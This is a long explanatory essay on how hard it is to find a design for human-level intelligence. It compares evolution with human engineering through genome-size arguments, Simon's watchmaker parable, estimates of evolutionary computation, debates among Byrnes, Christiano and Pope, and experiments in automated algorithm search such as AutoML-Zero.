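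A reward function is also a little longer than it looks because, like the edit to the ape, it depends on a lot already being in place. The line "if a spider is close, flinch" relies on other code that recognizes spiders. In the brain, a second, largely innate visual system in the midbrain, the superior colliculus, recognizes them, and the genome has to specify that system too.

Researchers disagree about how general the learning part is. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes an experiment in which a team led by Mriganka Sur rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. This region developed a map of orientations like the one in the visual cortex, but less orderly, and the ferrets could learn to respond to flashes of light from different directions. The result fits the view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that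 all significant mental algorithms are learned. On that view, only the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held instead that intelligence comes from a great diversity of mechanisms rather than from a single principle. The ferret experiment is evidence against the strongest version of his view, although its tests of vision were crude.

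If Minsky is right, the design would be longer, but not necessarily harder to find. If researchers can test a hundred mechanisms separately, they can also find them separately, like the ten blocks of the 40-bit string. A single general algorithm could be much shorter yet take longer to find if partial versions of it do nothing useful.

### Kurzweil and Myers on the size of the genome

In August 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued publicly about what the size of the genome implies about the brain's complexity. Kurzweil had predicted that people would reverse-engineer the brain, working out its principles well enough to reproduce them in software. Press reports said this would take ten years, which he corrected to twenty.

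1. The genome holds about 800 million bytes.
2. Lossless compression, which removes repetition without losing information, reduces this to 50 million.
3. About half of that describes the brain, and 25 million bytes correspond to a million lines of code.

Kurzweil overestimates how much lossless compression can shrink the genome. Even specialized programs save only about a fifth of its size, because old copies of a repeated sequence have accumulated different mutations. His figure of 50 million bytes is still a reasonable rough estimate, since the functional tenth of the genome comes to 75 million. He also compares compressed DNA with uncompressed program text. Program text typically compresses to a quarter of its size or less, so 25 million compressed bytes would correspond to at least four million lines. Neither correction weakens his argument much, because he was answering people who expected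 trillions of lines.

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers denied that the brain's design is in the genome at all. He argued that the genome is only data and that the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), he added that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple. Likewise, a small starting point doesn't limit the complexity of a process that takes in more information as it runs.

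The analogy works for an adult's brain, which contains a language, a trade and decades of memories that were never in the genome, but it works less well for a newborn's. Programmers design the games that run on a processor, and an embryo would need a comparable source of design beyond the genome. The egg cell and the womb are candidates, but genes specify most of their machinery too. Chance also adds information. Myers points out that no two neurons of a certain common type are alike and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. But identical twins have the same genome and different fine wiring, and both grow up intelligent, so researchers don't need to copy one particular arrangement.

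Kurzweil therefore establishes an upper limit on the length of the inherited design for a brain that can learn as a child does, given a cell that can read it. A computer would need additional code to interpret the design, in the worst case a simulator of embryonic chemistry. That simulator might not be very long, but running it for a whole embryo is far beyond any computer, so in practice researchers would need a different description of the same principles.

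Myers shows that this limit doesn't cap the effort needed to work out the design. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein that is active in the brain and helps to control cell growth. Its sequence of 184 amino acids fits into about 100 bytes. Biologists couldn't read its function off those bytes and had to discover it by altering proteins and measuring the effects on other proteins. He also complained that nobody could yet predict how a protein folds. AI programs have since become good at that, but knowing a protein's shape still leaves much unknown about what it does in a cell.

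Kurzweil and Myers disagreed less than their tone suggests. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that both agreed that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome, and that one has to examine the brain itself. But Kurzweil had no argument connecting the length of the program to his date. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, and knowing that one of them would work doesn't show that anyone can write it within twenty years.

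### Too compressed to design

The blogger Malmesbury argued in January 2025 that evolved mechanisms are too compressed for people to design. Engineers like to give each part one job so they can understand and test it on its own, but a single feature of an evolved organism may do several jobs at once.

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* has a mechanism of this kind. When food runs out, it divides into a large compartment and a small one, and the small one becomes a spore. Both have the same DNA but must switch on different genes. At first only about a third of the chromosome is inside the small compartment, and a molecular pump takes several minutes to pull in the rest. One protein that blocks the spore program breaks down quickly, and its gene is on the part that arrives late. The small compartment therefore runs short of the blocker for a while, which helps start the spore program there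 and not in the large one. The gene's position serves as a timer without adding any letters to the DNA.

An engineer would be unlikely to think of this design, but wouldn't need to. A separate timer and sensor would do the same job with more parts, and each part could be tested alone. That makes the design longer but easier to find. Finding a 40-bit string takes 5.5 × 10^11 tests on average if the only feedback is whether the whole string is correct. Finding an 80-bit design made of twenty four-bit blocks takes at most 320 tests if each block can be tested separately. The second design is twice as long, but the search is more than a billion times shorter, and the extra bytes matter little to a programmer.

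This reply requires that a longer, more modular design exists and that researchers can recognize its parts. An engineer could list what the spore needs. Nobody has such a list for intelligence, and the cortex is a discouraging example. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, which together run a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Dozens of published theories about what the layers do contradict each other, and simulations based on them have no practical use. If Byrnes is right, the cortex repeats a short design that neuroscientists still haven't worked out after decades of trying.

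Byrnes compares this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He sees no reason to infer that the proof must be complicated, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

### Finding the long version first

Researchers may also be able to reach a short design by starting with a long one. Shuvaev and colleagues did this on a small scale. To study how a small genome could give an animal skills at birth, they used two artificial neural networks. A large network performs a task, and a much smaller one represents the genome and contains the rules for wiring the large one. The small network receives the labels of two neurons, each a short string of zeros and ones, and returns the strength of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair of neurons builds the large network.

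In the simplest experiment, a large network with about 600,000 weights learned to recognize handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy after ordinary training. A genome network with about 2,000 weights, a 322-fold compression, produced a large network that reached 94 percent without any training of its own. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the genome network had captured the arrangement of the weights as well as their distribution.

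| Task | Compression | Performance before any further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94 percent, against 98 percent for the trained network |
| Color photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76 percent, against 89 percent |
| The video game BeamRider | 492-fold | nearly that of the trained network |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to that of the trained network |

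Compression sometimes improved what the networks had learned. Without it, the cheetah often found odd ways to move forward, such as sliding along on its back, and these failed when the researchers increased gravity by half. The compressed version ran normally. It also did poorly at first in the stronger gravity, but adapted much faster. But rules from the digit task slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothing, and in the photograph task the compressed networks performed better at first but then learned no faster than others.

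Shuvaev and colleagues searched for the rules in a way that didn't resemble evolution. They trained the large network for several steps by gradient descent, then trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights. The genome network then generated a new large network, and they repeated the process. Each round therefore passed on what the large network had learned during its "lifetime", which animals can't do through their genes. They call this biologically unrealistic, but chose it because it is more efficient than evolution, which has no gradient to follow.

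The experiments therefore show that some short designs are easy to find by first finding a long version and then compressing it. They don't show that this works for a general learning algorithm, because the compressed rules contained particular skills, such as recognizing digits, and the researchers supplied the learning algorithm themselves. To compress human-level intelligence this way, they would first need a large system that has it.

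### Language models as a different route

Large language models are the best test so far of whether researchers can do without evolution's design. The code for training one can be short. A well-known public program for training a small model, nanoGPT, is about 600 lines of Python, or 30 kilobytes, though it relies on large software libraries and on chips that took decades to develop. The code that companies use is much longer. Most of what a model can do comes from its training data, which for a large model exceeds ten trillion words and parts of words.

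| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Short design | 7.5 megabytes, by Yudkowsky's estimate | 30 kilobytes of code for a small model |
| What it relies on | a cell, a womb, a family | software libraries, chips, the writings of millions of people |
| Words encountered | perhaps 100 million by the age of thirteen | more than 10 trillion for a large model |
| Where the learning is stored | about 100 trillion connections | billions of weights or more |

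Neural Networks and Deep Learning expresses doubt that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements AI. Whether language models refute this depends on whether we count only the training code or also the data and weights. The training code can be that short, but it produces intelligent behavior only after processing the data, and no short program contains the resulting weights.

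The data also change the starting point of the search. People wrote the data after evolution had produced human intelligence, so they contain explanations, arguments, proofs and working programs. Given the data, the remaining description can be short, for the same reason that the edit to an ape is short. Evolution had nothing comparable to draw on, but children do, because they also learn much of what they know from other people.

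By late 2026 the best models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work as agents, alone or in large teams. AI has also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Researchers developed these abilities without understanding the cortex, though it took a great deal of trial and error with other designs. They did not have to find the design that evolution found, at least for these abilities.

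People still learn more from less data than models do. A large model encounters about 100,000 times as many words as a child does by age thirteen. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also see and touch things and start with an evolved brain, while a model learns dozens of languages and far more facts than any child. But these differences don't fully explain such a large gap. Asterisk also points out that a model's store of knowledge is fixed once training ends. A model can use new information in a conversation, but this doesn't change its weights. People keep learning, and Byrnes gives the example of someone who improves rapidly within a few hours of operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot.

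Byrnes thinks this gap shows that language models lack a simple core of intelligence that the brain has, and that no amount of scaling or further training will supply it. In June 2025 he predicted that they would never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He expects a brain-like algorithm to do such things after training from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, and guesses that finding it will take 5 to 25 years. The brain shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but not that human-level AI requires it, because developers can make up for an inefficient algorithm with more data and computing power, as they have with language models in programming and mathematics. This is harder where useful data are scarce or a system has to keep learning on the job, and in those cases researchers may still need something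 closer to what evolution found.

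## What can researchers do that natural selection cannot, and the reverse?

Unlike natural selection, researchers can plan, test parts of a system separately and read about what others have tried. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky infers that no stage on the way to human-level intelligence should be harder for engineers than it was for natural selection.

The wheel is a design that engineers can find more easily than natural selection can. Freely rotating wheels are highly efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times. One is in ATP synthase, an enzyme with a spinning rotor that makes the cell's main energy carrier. Half a wheel is useless to an animal, and a whole one is hard to grow from tissue, so selection hardly ever produces one. An engineer can picture the whole wheel, notice problems and fix them before building anything.

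Natural selection cannot favor a harmful change because it will lead to a gain later, whereas engineers routinely accept such losses. The lack of wheels in animals is not a clear-cut example of this difference. A living wheel would need blood vessels and nerves across a joint that can turn without limit, but animals may also lack wheels partly because wheels do badly on rough ground and would not help them much.

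Yudkowsky acknowledges that natural selection has a long head start, since it had been improving nervous systems for more than 500 million years before anyone tried to build an AI. He finds this less intimidating because selection is so slow. He asks readers to imagine a car industry in which every 2 percent improvement to the engine took a thousand generations to catch on, and had only a 4 percent chance of doing so.

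### The premise that carries the argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence, although it is slow and blind.
2. Engineers can make any improvement that selection can make, at the same cost or less.
3. So no stage on the way to human-level intelligence is harder for engineers than it was for selection.
4. The stage from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took selection far less time than everything before it.
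5. So engineers who have built the equivalent of *Homo erectus* will reach human-level AI soon afterwards.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps alone. Suppose the difficulty for selection was 1,000 units up to *Homo erectus* and 10 units after that, while engineers face 9 units in each stage. Both stages are then easier for engineers than for selection, yet engineers who have reached *Homo erectus* still have half their work to do. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which the first stage takes engineers eighty years and the second ninety. He would be astonished to see it, because nothing we have observed suggests that difficulty for engineers differs from difficulty for selection in such a peculiar way. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, and he thinks anyone who could build the shared part could also build the rest of a human brain.

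In a footnote he says that if it happened anyway, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, using methods that did not carry over to what modern humans can do. Language models make this a real possibility, since little of their design comes from an ape's brain.

The rest of the argument depends on step 2. Shulman and Bostrom examine a very similar premise and point out that it has to be supported by evidence about how good engineers are, which the evolutionary record can't provide. They add that anyone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because engineers that good could also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

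Step 2 is not true of everything. A bacterium can copy itself in twenty minutes, and Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that engineers had not yet built a machine that fully copies itself. He also argues that a problem natural selection solved after 10^100 tries can't be very hard in an absolute sense, because selection is such a poor search method. That follows only if the problem has structure that a smarter searcher can use. Guessing a 332-bit key also takes about 10^100 tries, and if the cipher has no weakness, intelligence doesn't reduce that number.

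"Difficulty" also combines several quantities:

search time = tests needed × time per test ÷ tests run side by side

Insight mainly reduces the number of tests researchers need, while evolution ran an enormous number of tests at the same time. If each test takes equally long, a researcher who needs a millionth as many tests as evolution but can run only a billionth as many at once will take a thousand times as long.

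### Planning ahead

People who want to fly can work out that flight requires lift, power and control, then ask what each of those requires, until they reach something they know how to build. Each answer rules out candidates without a test. If reasoning correctly rules out all but one candidate in a thousand, a pass-or-fail search becomes a thousand times shorter, though wrong reasoning may rule out the design that works. Natural selection, by contrast, spreads a mutation only if it already helps.

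For the same reason, researchers can work on a design that is still worse than the existing one. The first jet engines burned more fuel and wore out much sooner than piston engines, and a process that always kept the better engine would have discarded them. Researchers can also make two changes at once. In a population of 10,000, the two-step regulatory switch described earlier takes almost 9 million generations to arise, but a researcher who knew which two letters to change could change both in one experiment.

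It is hard for researchers to know which changes to combine. A design with 1,000 possible changes has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. The freedom to try combinations therefore saves little unless researchers have a theory, or at least a good hunch, about which few to try.

### Two watchmakers

A searcher can avoid trying most combinations of parts by building and testing the parts separately. *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962), illustrates this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch instead of one, but when the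 phone rings he loses only the assembly he is working on.

Let p be the chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Completing an assembly of k parts, including the work lost to interruptions, takes on average

((1/(1 − p))^k − 1) / p

steps. With p = 0.01, Tempus needs 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly, or 1,174 for all 111, so he works nearly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's own figure was 4,000. The computer scientist Jerome Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, his teaching notes on the paper, explains that Simon multiplied in the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per assembly.

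Hora's advantage depends heavily on p, the chance that the phone rings as a part is added. If it rings only once per thousand parts, Tempus needs 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116, a saving that hardly justifies the work of designing the units.

Simon meant the parable to apply to evolution. Complex organisms can evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, so natural selection can build in stages, as Hora does, wherever a half-finished organ is already useful. Researchers can build this way more often, because their intermediate products only have to pass a test on a workbench and don't have to keep an animal alive. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested some 200 model wings in a wind tunnel, which was far cheaper than building 200 aircraft.

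But they knew that a wing was a part worth testing. Nobody yet knows the correct way to divide intelligence into parts, and Saltzer warns that the correct division of a system can be very hard to find among thousands of wrong ones that look equally plausible.

### Finding out why something failed

Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that an animal's number of descendants is poor feedback, and compares it to running a business for years, making millions or billions of decisions, and learning only whether the business went bankrupt. The cause could have been the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a war abroad. With only that one bit of feedback, the best an owner can do is start many businesses, run them differently and see which survive.

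Gwern compares three ways of training a program by trial and error. An evolutionary method runs thousands of slightly different neural networks on a game and uses only their final scores.

The policy gradients method also uses the moves. Suppose a network plays 100 games of Pong, with 200 moves in each, and wins 12. Training then makes all 2,400 moves in the games it won more likely and all 17,600 moves in the games it lost less likely. This makes many good moves less likely because they occurred in lost games, but over thousands of games good moves turn up more often in wins. Even this crude use of information reduces the number of games needed by a factor of 3 to 10 compared with the evolutionary method.

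The third method, PILCO, learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to trace how each setting of the program affected the result. It can learn a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, within 10 attempts, while policy gradients can struggle to do so within 10,000. However, PILCO needs so much computation that it can't handle tasks much more complex than this one.

An engineer who takes a broken machine apart is in a position like PILCO's. A good model of the system can be worth a factor of a thousand, but researchers get that benefit only for systems they understand well enough to model. When a training run goes wrong, they may have little more than a disappointing score and several possible explanations.

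### Borrowing and copying

Genes hardly ever pass between animal species. Yudkowsky notes that our ancestors pulled far ahead of chimpanzees partly because no improvement on the human line could enter the chimpanzee gene pool. Researchers, by contrast, can take solutions from anywhere. Training a neural network uses calculus from the seventeenth century and runs on chips that companies first developed for video games. Each bit that an existing solution shares with the one researchers need can halve the remaining search, so borrowing can shorten the search by a very large factor.

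Researchers can also take ideas from brains, which prove that a solution exists and contain hints about what it looks like. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an image-recognition network modeled on the visual cortex, where similar detectors respond to different places in the field of view. The networks that developed from this idea use the same small detector everywhere in an image. For an image of a million pixels, a shared detector covering nine pixels at a time needs nine weights, whereas separate detectors for every position would need nine million. A participant in the forum discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has gained more from brains than from evolution, and reports knowing of no advance inspired by evolution.

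Researchers can copy biology only to a limited extent, as the contradictory theories of the cortex show. Yudkowsky thinks people often overstate the value of reverse-engineering biology, but he notes that "we do have mice on hand" if AI proves incredibly hard for mysterious reasons.

### What evolution had more of

Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. About 10^19 insects are alive today. No laboratory can test whole designs on anything like this scale.

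The human line has had only about 2.6 billion births since it split from chimpanzees. Evolution's advantage in numbers therefore applies mainly to the long period before the split, when animals acquired the abilities that humans and chimpanzees share. That is also the period of its head start, so researchers are at the greatest disadvantage when they have to find those abilities themselves.

Natural selection also tested everything that affected reproduction, because each organism had to find food, avoid predators, resist disease and raise young in the real world. Researchers have to choose what to measure, and a system can score well without having the ability they wanted. Gwern therefore describes evolution as slow but reliable in what it selects for, and most faster methods as liable to optimize for the wrong thing.

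Researchers can combine learning with selection. In a 2018 project, DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. Within each match, the agents learned quickly from points for flags and attacks. But an agent might collect points while its team lost, so a slower process of selection kept the agents whose teams won and replaced the others with altered copies of the winners. This selection could also change how much each kind of point counted.

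Finally, selection can use a design that nobody understands, such as the soil bacterium's use of a gene's position as a timer. An engineer who insists on understanding every part will miss such designs. AI researchers don't always insist on this, since nobody chooses the billions of weights in a neural network by reasoning about them. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers keep trying to build expert knowledge into their systems, an approach that, in Michael Nielsen's summary, "gets beaten again and again" by search and learning with large amounts of computation. Researchers have thus adopted part of evolution's approach, but gradient descent gives them information about every weight at each step, which evolution doesn't have.

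### How much computing did evolution do?

If all else failed, researchers could in principle rerun evolution on computers. Several writers have estimated how much computing this would take, hoping to find an upper limit on the amount needed for human-level AI.

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because simulating an animal's brain takes the most computation when testing its intelligence. They assume 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating 10^25 neurons over a billion years within one year would require running them a billion times faster than life, which is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed. The most abstract models of a neuron need about one operation per second, and the most detailed about 10^10, so the computer would need between 10^34 and 10^44 operations per second.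 Shulman and Bostrom give 10^31 as the lower end, which seems a thousand times too low for their figures. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated about 10^41 operations. Her estimate agrees with the lower end because she also assumed about 10^25 operations per second for all the animals alive at one time. She gave this method a weight of only 10 percent among the several she used to estimate the requirements for AI.

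The same method also applies to the human line alone. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the human population before agriculture was under 10^7, with fewer than 10^11 neurons per person. At one operation per neuron per second, that gives at most 2 × 10^32 operations over 6.5 million years.

| What the figure covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| All animals for a billion years, most detailed neuron model | 3 × 10^51 |
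| All animals for a billion years, most abstract neuron model | 3 × 10^41 |
| Cotra's estimate for the same period | 10^41 |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees, most abstract model | at most 2 × 10^32 |
| One of the largest AI training runs of 2025 | roughly 5 × 10^26 |

By this count, the step from ape to human took less than a billionth of the computation in the history of nervous systems, which supports the view that the last step was comparatively small. That would help researchers only if they already had the equivalent of an ape to start from, and even then the step would take several hundred thousand times as much computation as a very large training run.

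These figures could be too low to serve as upper limits. They leave out bodies and surroundings, which evolution did not have to simulate, and a physically exact simulation of those would be infeasible. They also leave out everything before the first neuron, although Baum argues that the organization of genomes had already made the later search more effective. If human intelligence required a very unlikely event, rerunning evolution once would probably not produce it.

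Estimates of the search effort based on evolution could also be far too high. Much of evolution's selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers could avoid much of this waste. They could select directly for reasoning, make the tests gradually harder, and use simple artificial worlds in which running a test takes far less computation than simulating a whole life.

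Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Starting from 10^41 operations, a saving of 5 orders leaves 10^36, billions of times more than the largest training runs, while a saving of 25 leaves 10^16, which a single graphics card can do in a few minutes. We can infer very little about how much computation researchers need from a limit that uncertain. The limit also applies only to a search that imitates evolution, and researchers may have a method that needs much less computation.

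### Will people write the learning algorithm?

Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, both in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) and in his reply to Yudkowsky about the 7.5 megabytes. The alternative he considers is that developers will set up an automated search, like evolution, that discovers a mind whose workings nobody understands. He calls the search the outer algorithm and the mind the inner one.

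His main argument is that automated search works well for designs that are quick to test and too complicated for people to write down. An image classifier meets both conditions, since a computer can run it thousands of times a second and it has to reflect many details of how trucks and trees look. Automated search is less suited to learning algorithms, because testing how well one learns may take weeks on a supercomputer, and its principles can be simple, such as the principle that things seen before are likely to appear again.

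An outer search also gets very little information if every test takes weeks or months. Suppose it tests a thousand learning algorithms side by side each month and keeps the best. Picking one out of a thousand gives about 10 bits, so ten years would give 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. Byrnes concludes that such a search can tune a few settings of an algorithm people have designed, but can't design one from scratch. He guesses that it would take hundreds or a few thousand bits to specify the layout of the cortex, including its many regions and their connections. Those bits could come from a mixture of automated search, anatomy and educated guesses.

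Gwern objected in the comments that Byrnes had ignored research in which outer searches found learning algorithms. One example was a 2021 study by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects earlier predictions using later ones. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied only one formula, with at most 104 bits of information by his calculation, while people had written the thousands of lines of code around it and deliberately chosen a search space that contained the known method.

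The search did find a learning rule, and the rule's 13 bytes (104 bits) are far too many to find by blind guessing. But researchers had already reduced the problem to finding those 13 bytes, much as an edit to an ape's genome can be short because of what the genome already contains.

Paul Christiano raised a more fundamental objection in the same discussion. He pointed out that machine learning already relies on automated search far more than aircraft design or robotics ever did, so the history of those fields may be a poor guide. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, can read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it. In that sense, the trained model is itself a learning algorithm, and gradient descent found it. Byrnes accepted that this is a kind of learning but doubted it was the right kind, because the model cannot keep adding to its knowledge without further training.

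Christiano seems to be right on the narrower question. People designed the network and the training method, but nobody designed the procedure a language model follows to use new information in a conversation. His explanation also fits Byrnes's argument about how much computation a search needs. Testing an altered weight does not require training a new model from scratch, so the search that found this procedure got far more feedback than a search over whole training methods would.

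They also disagreed about speed. Byrnes argued that an algorithm discovered inside a fixed type of network would run many times slower than one people wrote, much as sorting a list by multiplying matrices is slower than sorting it directly. Christiano expected a slowdown of much less than tenfold for almost any useful algorithm. He thought the slow progress of fully automated approaches meant that they might need 10^33 operations instead of 10^28, not that they would fail.

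### Evolution threw most of its learning away

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives another reason not to use evolution as a model of AI development. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI abilities that some people fear, similar to the jump humans made when culture began to develop rapidly.

Pope describes evolution as two nested processes. The inner one is an animal's learning during its life, and the outer one changes the genes a little in each generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years. When the animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Once humans could pass on knowledge, some of what they learned survived. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would have accumulated information about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

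On this account, the human jump came from correcting an extraordinary waste, and AI developers have no comparable waste to correct. They put most of their computation into one large model and use smaller ones to choose its settings, rather than training billions of small models, deleting them and keeping only a slight change to the training code. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation to tune the design of GPT-4, its 2023 model, as it did for the final training run.

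The factor of 100,000 is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, and an update in a brain may not contain as much useful information as a genetic change. But the structural difference still weakens any forecast that applies evolution's timescale directly to AI. Pope allows that AI could still progress quickly by other means, such as AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data.

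His argument also implies that developers explore fewer learning algorithms than evolution did. Each evolutionary test of a brain design took lifetimes of learning, because there is no other way to see how well a brain learns. Developers avoid so much learning by testing few designs at full size, though they gain a great deal from the designs they have.

### When the researchers' advantage shrinks

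Good feedback reduces the number of tests needed, but each remaining test can take months. A hundred training runs in a row take 25 years if each lasts three months. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, says that extensive tuning is not feasible for training runs as large as GPT-4's.

OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from small models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power. With the computing power needed for one full-size run, researchers can try at least a thousand ideas this way, provided that small models react to them as large ones do. Researchers who rely on small tests will reject an idea that helps only in large models, much as natural selection eliminates a change that would help only later. They won't discover that an idea helps only in small models until after the large run.

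Some parts work only together, so testing them separately shows no benefit. A better memory may be worthless to a system that can't decide what to store, and a method for deciding what to store may be worthless without the memory. Researchers then have to guess the combination, and 1,000 candidates make about 500,000 pairs. A theory of how the parts interact would narrow the choice. Without one, researchers can't tell from a failed test of the whole system which part was wrong. Each test then provides about as little information as a trial in natural selection, and researchers can run far fewer tests.

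## What happens when computers search for algorithms automatically?

Researchers have used computers to search for learning algorithms since at least the early 1990s. These projects are the closest thing to experiments on how hard it is to find a short design, because the researchers choose the search space and the feedback, and can often count the candidates.

### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

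Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve complete learning algorithms with as little human design as possible. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up a small memory, predicted the answer for an example, and learned from the correct answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. The list followed a school curriculum that stops before calculus, so the search had to find the derivatives that gradient descent uses. The computer trained each program on examples, measured its errors on new ones, and gave the search only the resulting score.

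Real and colleagues measured how rare working programs are by generating programs at random and counting those that did better than a hand-written one. For linear regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, one program in 10^7 was acceptable. For harder but still trivial tasks, it was as few as one in 10^12, about the chance of guessing a 40-bit string. These tests allowed only the operations a known solution needs and fixed the program's length in advance, so working programs would be rarer still in an unrestricted space.

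The evolutionary method kept a population of programs. It repeatedly drew a few at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. On linear regression, the method was five times as efficient as random search, and the margin grew as the tasks got harder.

Random search found nothing once the data came from a small neural network, but evolution succeeded. When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single task, the winning program already had the right weights written into it. When they used as many as 100 tasks with different weights, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the backward calculation that gradient descent relies on.

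In this search space, the 11 instructions for predicting and learning take a little over 100 bits to specify, apart from a few constants. Finding one particular string of that length by blind guessing would take about 10^32 tests. Even at the highest speed that Real and colleagues report, the evolutionary run's 1,000 processor cores could have tried only about 4 × 10^12 programs in five days. The search could succeed with so few because many variants of the program work equally well and incomplete versions already reduce the error.

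In a less restricted experiment, the search could use nearly all the operations, and the programs had to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs. Ten thousand cores ran for five days and tried roughly 10^13 programs. In 13 of 20 runs, the result beat a simple two-layer neural network. The best program classified 84.1 percent of the full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for the two-layer network and 77.7 percent for a linear method. The search had rediscovered several techniques from the research literature. The most valuable was adding up the weights from all stages of training.

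These successes needed a lot of computation. In simplified runs on 1,000 cores, the basic evolutionary method never beat the two-layer network. Improvements such as recognizing programs that behave identically raised the success rate to about half. With ten cores, even the improved method failed in all 100 attempts.

Real and colleagues also built in knowledge beyond the list of operations by deciding that a program should have separate parts for predicting and learning, and that it should process one example at a time. The search space could not represent some techniques that the best image classifiers of the day used, such as convolution, in which one small detector scans the whole image. *AutoML-Zero* showed that evolution can find a simple learning algorithm from nearly nothing, but the algorithm was decades behind the best ones people had designed.

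### Searching where experts have already been

Most automated searches cover a much narrower space. In architecture search, for example, the computer only chooses how to connect parts that experts have designed. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested whether elaborate search methods did better than picking at random.

One of the two tests was a search for a cell, a small building block for networks that process text. The cell has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from one earlier node and applies one of four functions, which allows 8! × 4^8 = 2.6 billion cells, or 31 bits. Success is measured by perplexity, roughly the number of words the network is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

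| How the design was found | Search cost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, an early method | 10,000 processor days | 64.0 |
| ENAS, a faster successor | half a graphics-card day or more | 56.3 as published, 58.6 when others retrained its cell |
| DARTS, which uses gradients | 2 graphics-card days | 55.7 |
| Random choice, stopping poor candidates early | 2 graphics-card days | 56.4 |
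| Random choice, with weights shared between candidates | 1.25 graphics-card days | 55.5, and 56.5 in a second run |
| Human design with a better output layer | none | 54.4 |

The random search with early stopping tried just over 300 cells. The best of 300 random draws is typically in the top three-hundredth of the space, or about 8 bits of optimization. Good cells were common enough to find with so few draws because experts had already excluded nearly everything that doesn't work. Earlier papers had made random search look worse than it is by letting it try only one or eight cells. On the other test, image classification, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85 percent, compared with 2.89 percent for ENAS.

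The optimizer Lion came from a search space between these extremes. An optimizer is the part of a training program that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched programs built from 45 mathematical functions for one that would beat AdamW, the usual choice. They tested more than two million random programs, and even the best was much worse than AdamW, so they started their evolutionary search from AdamW.

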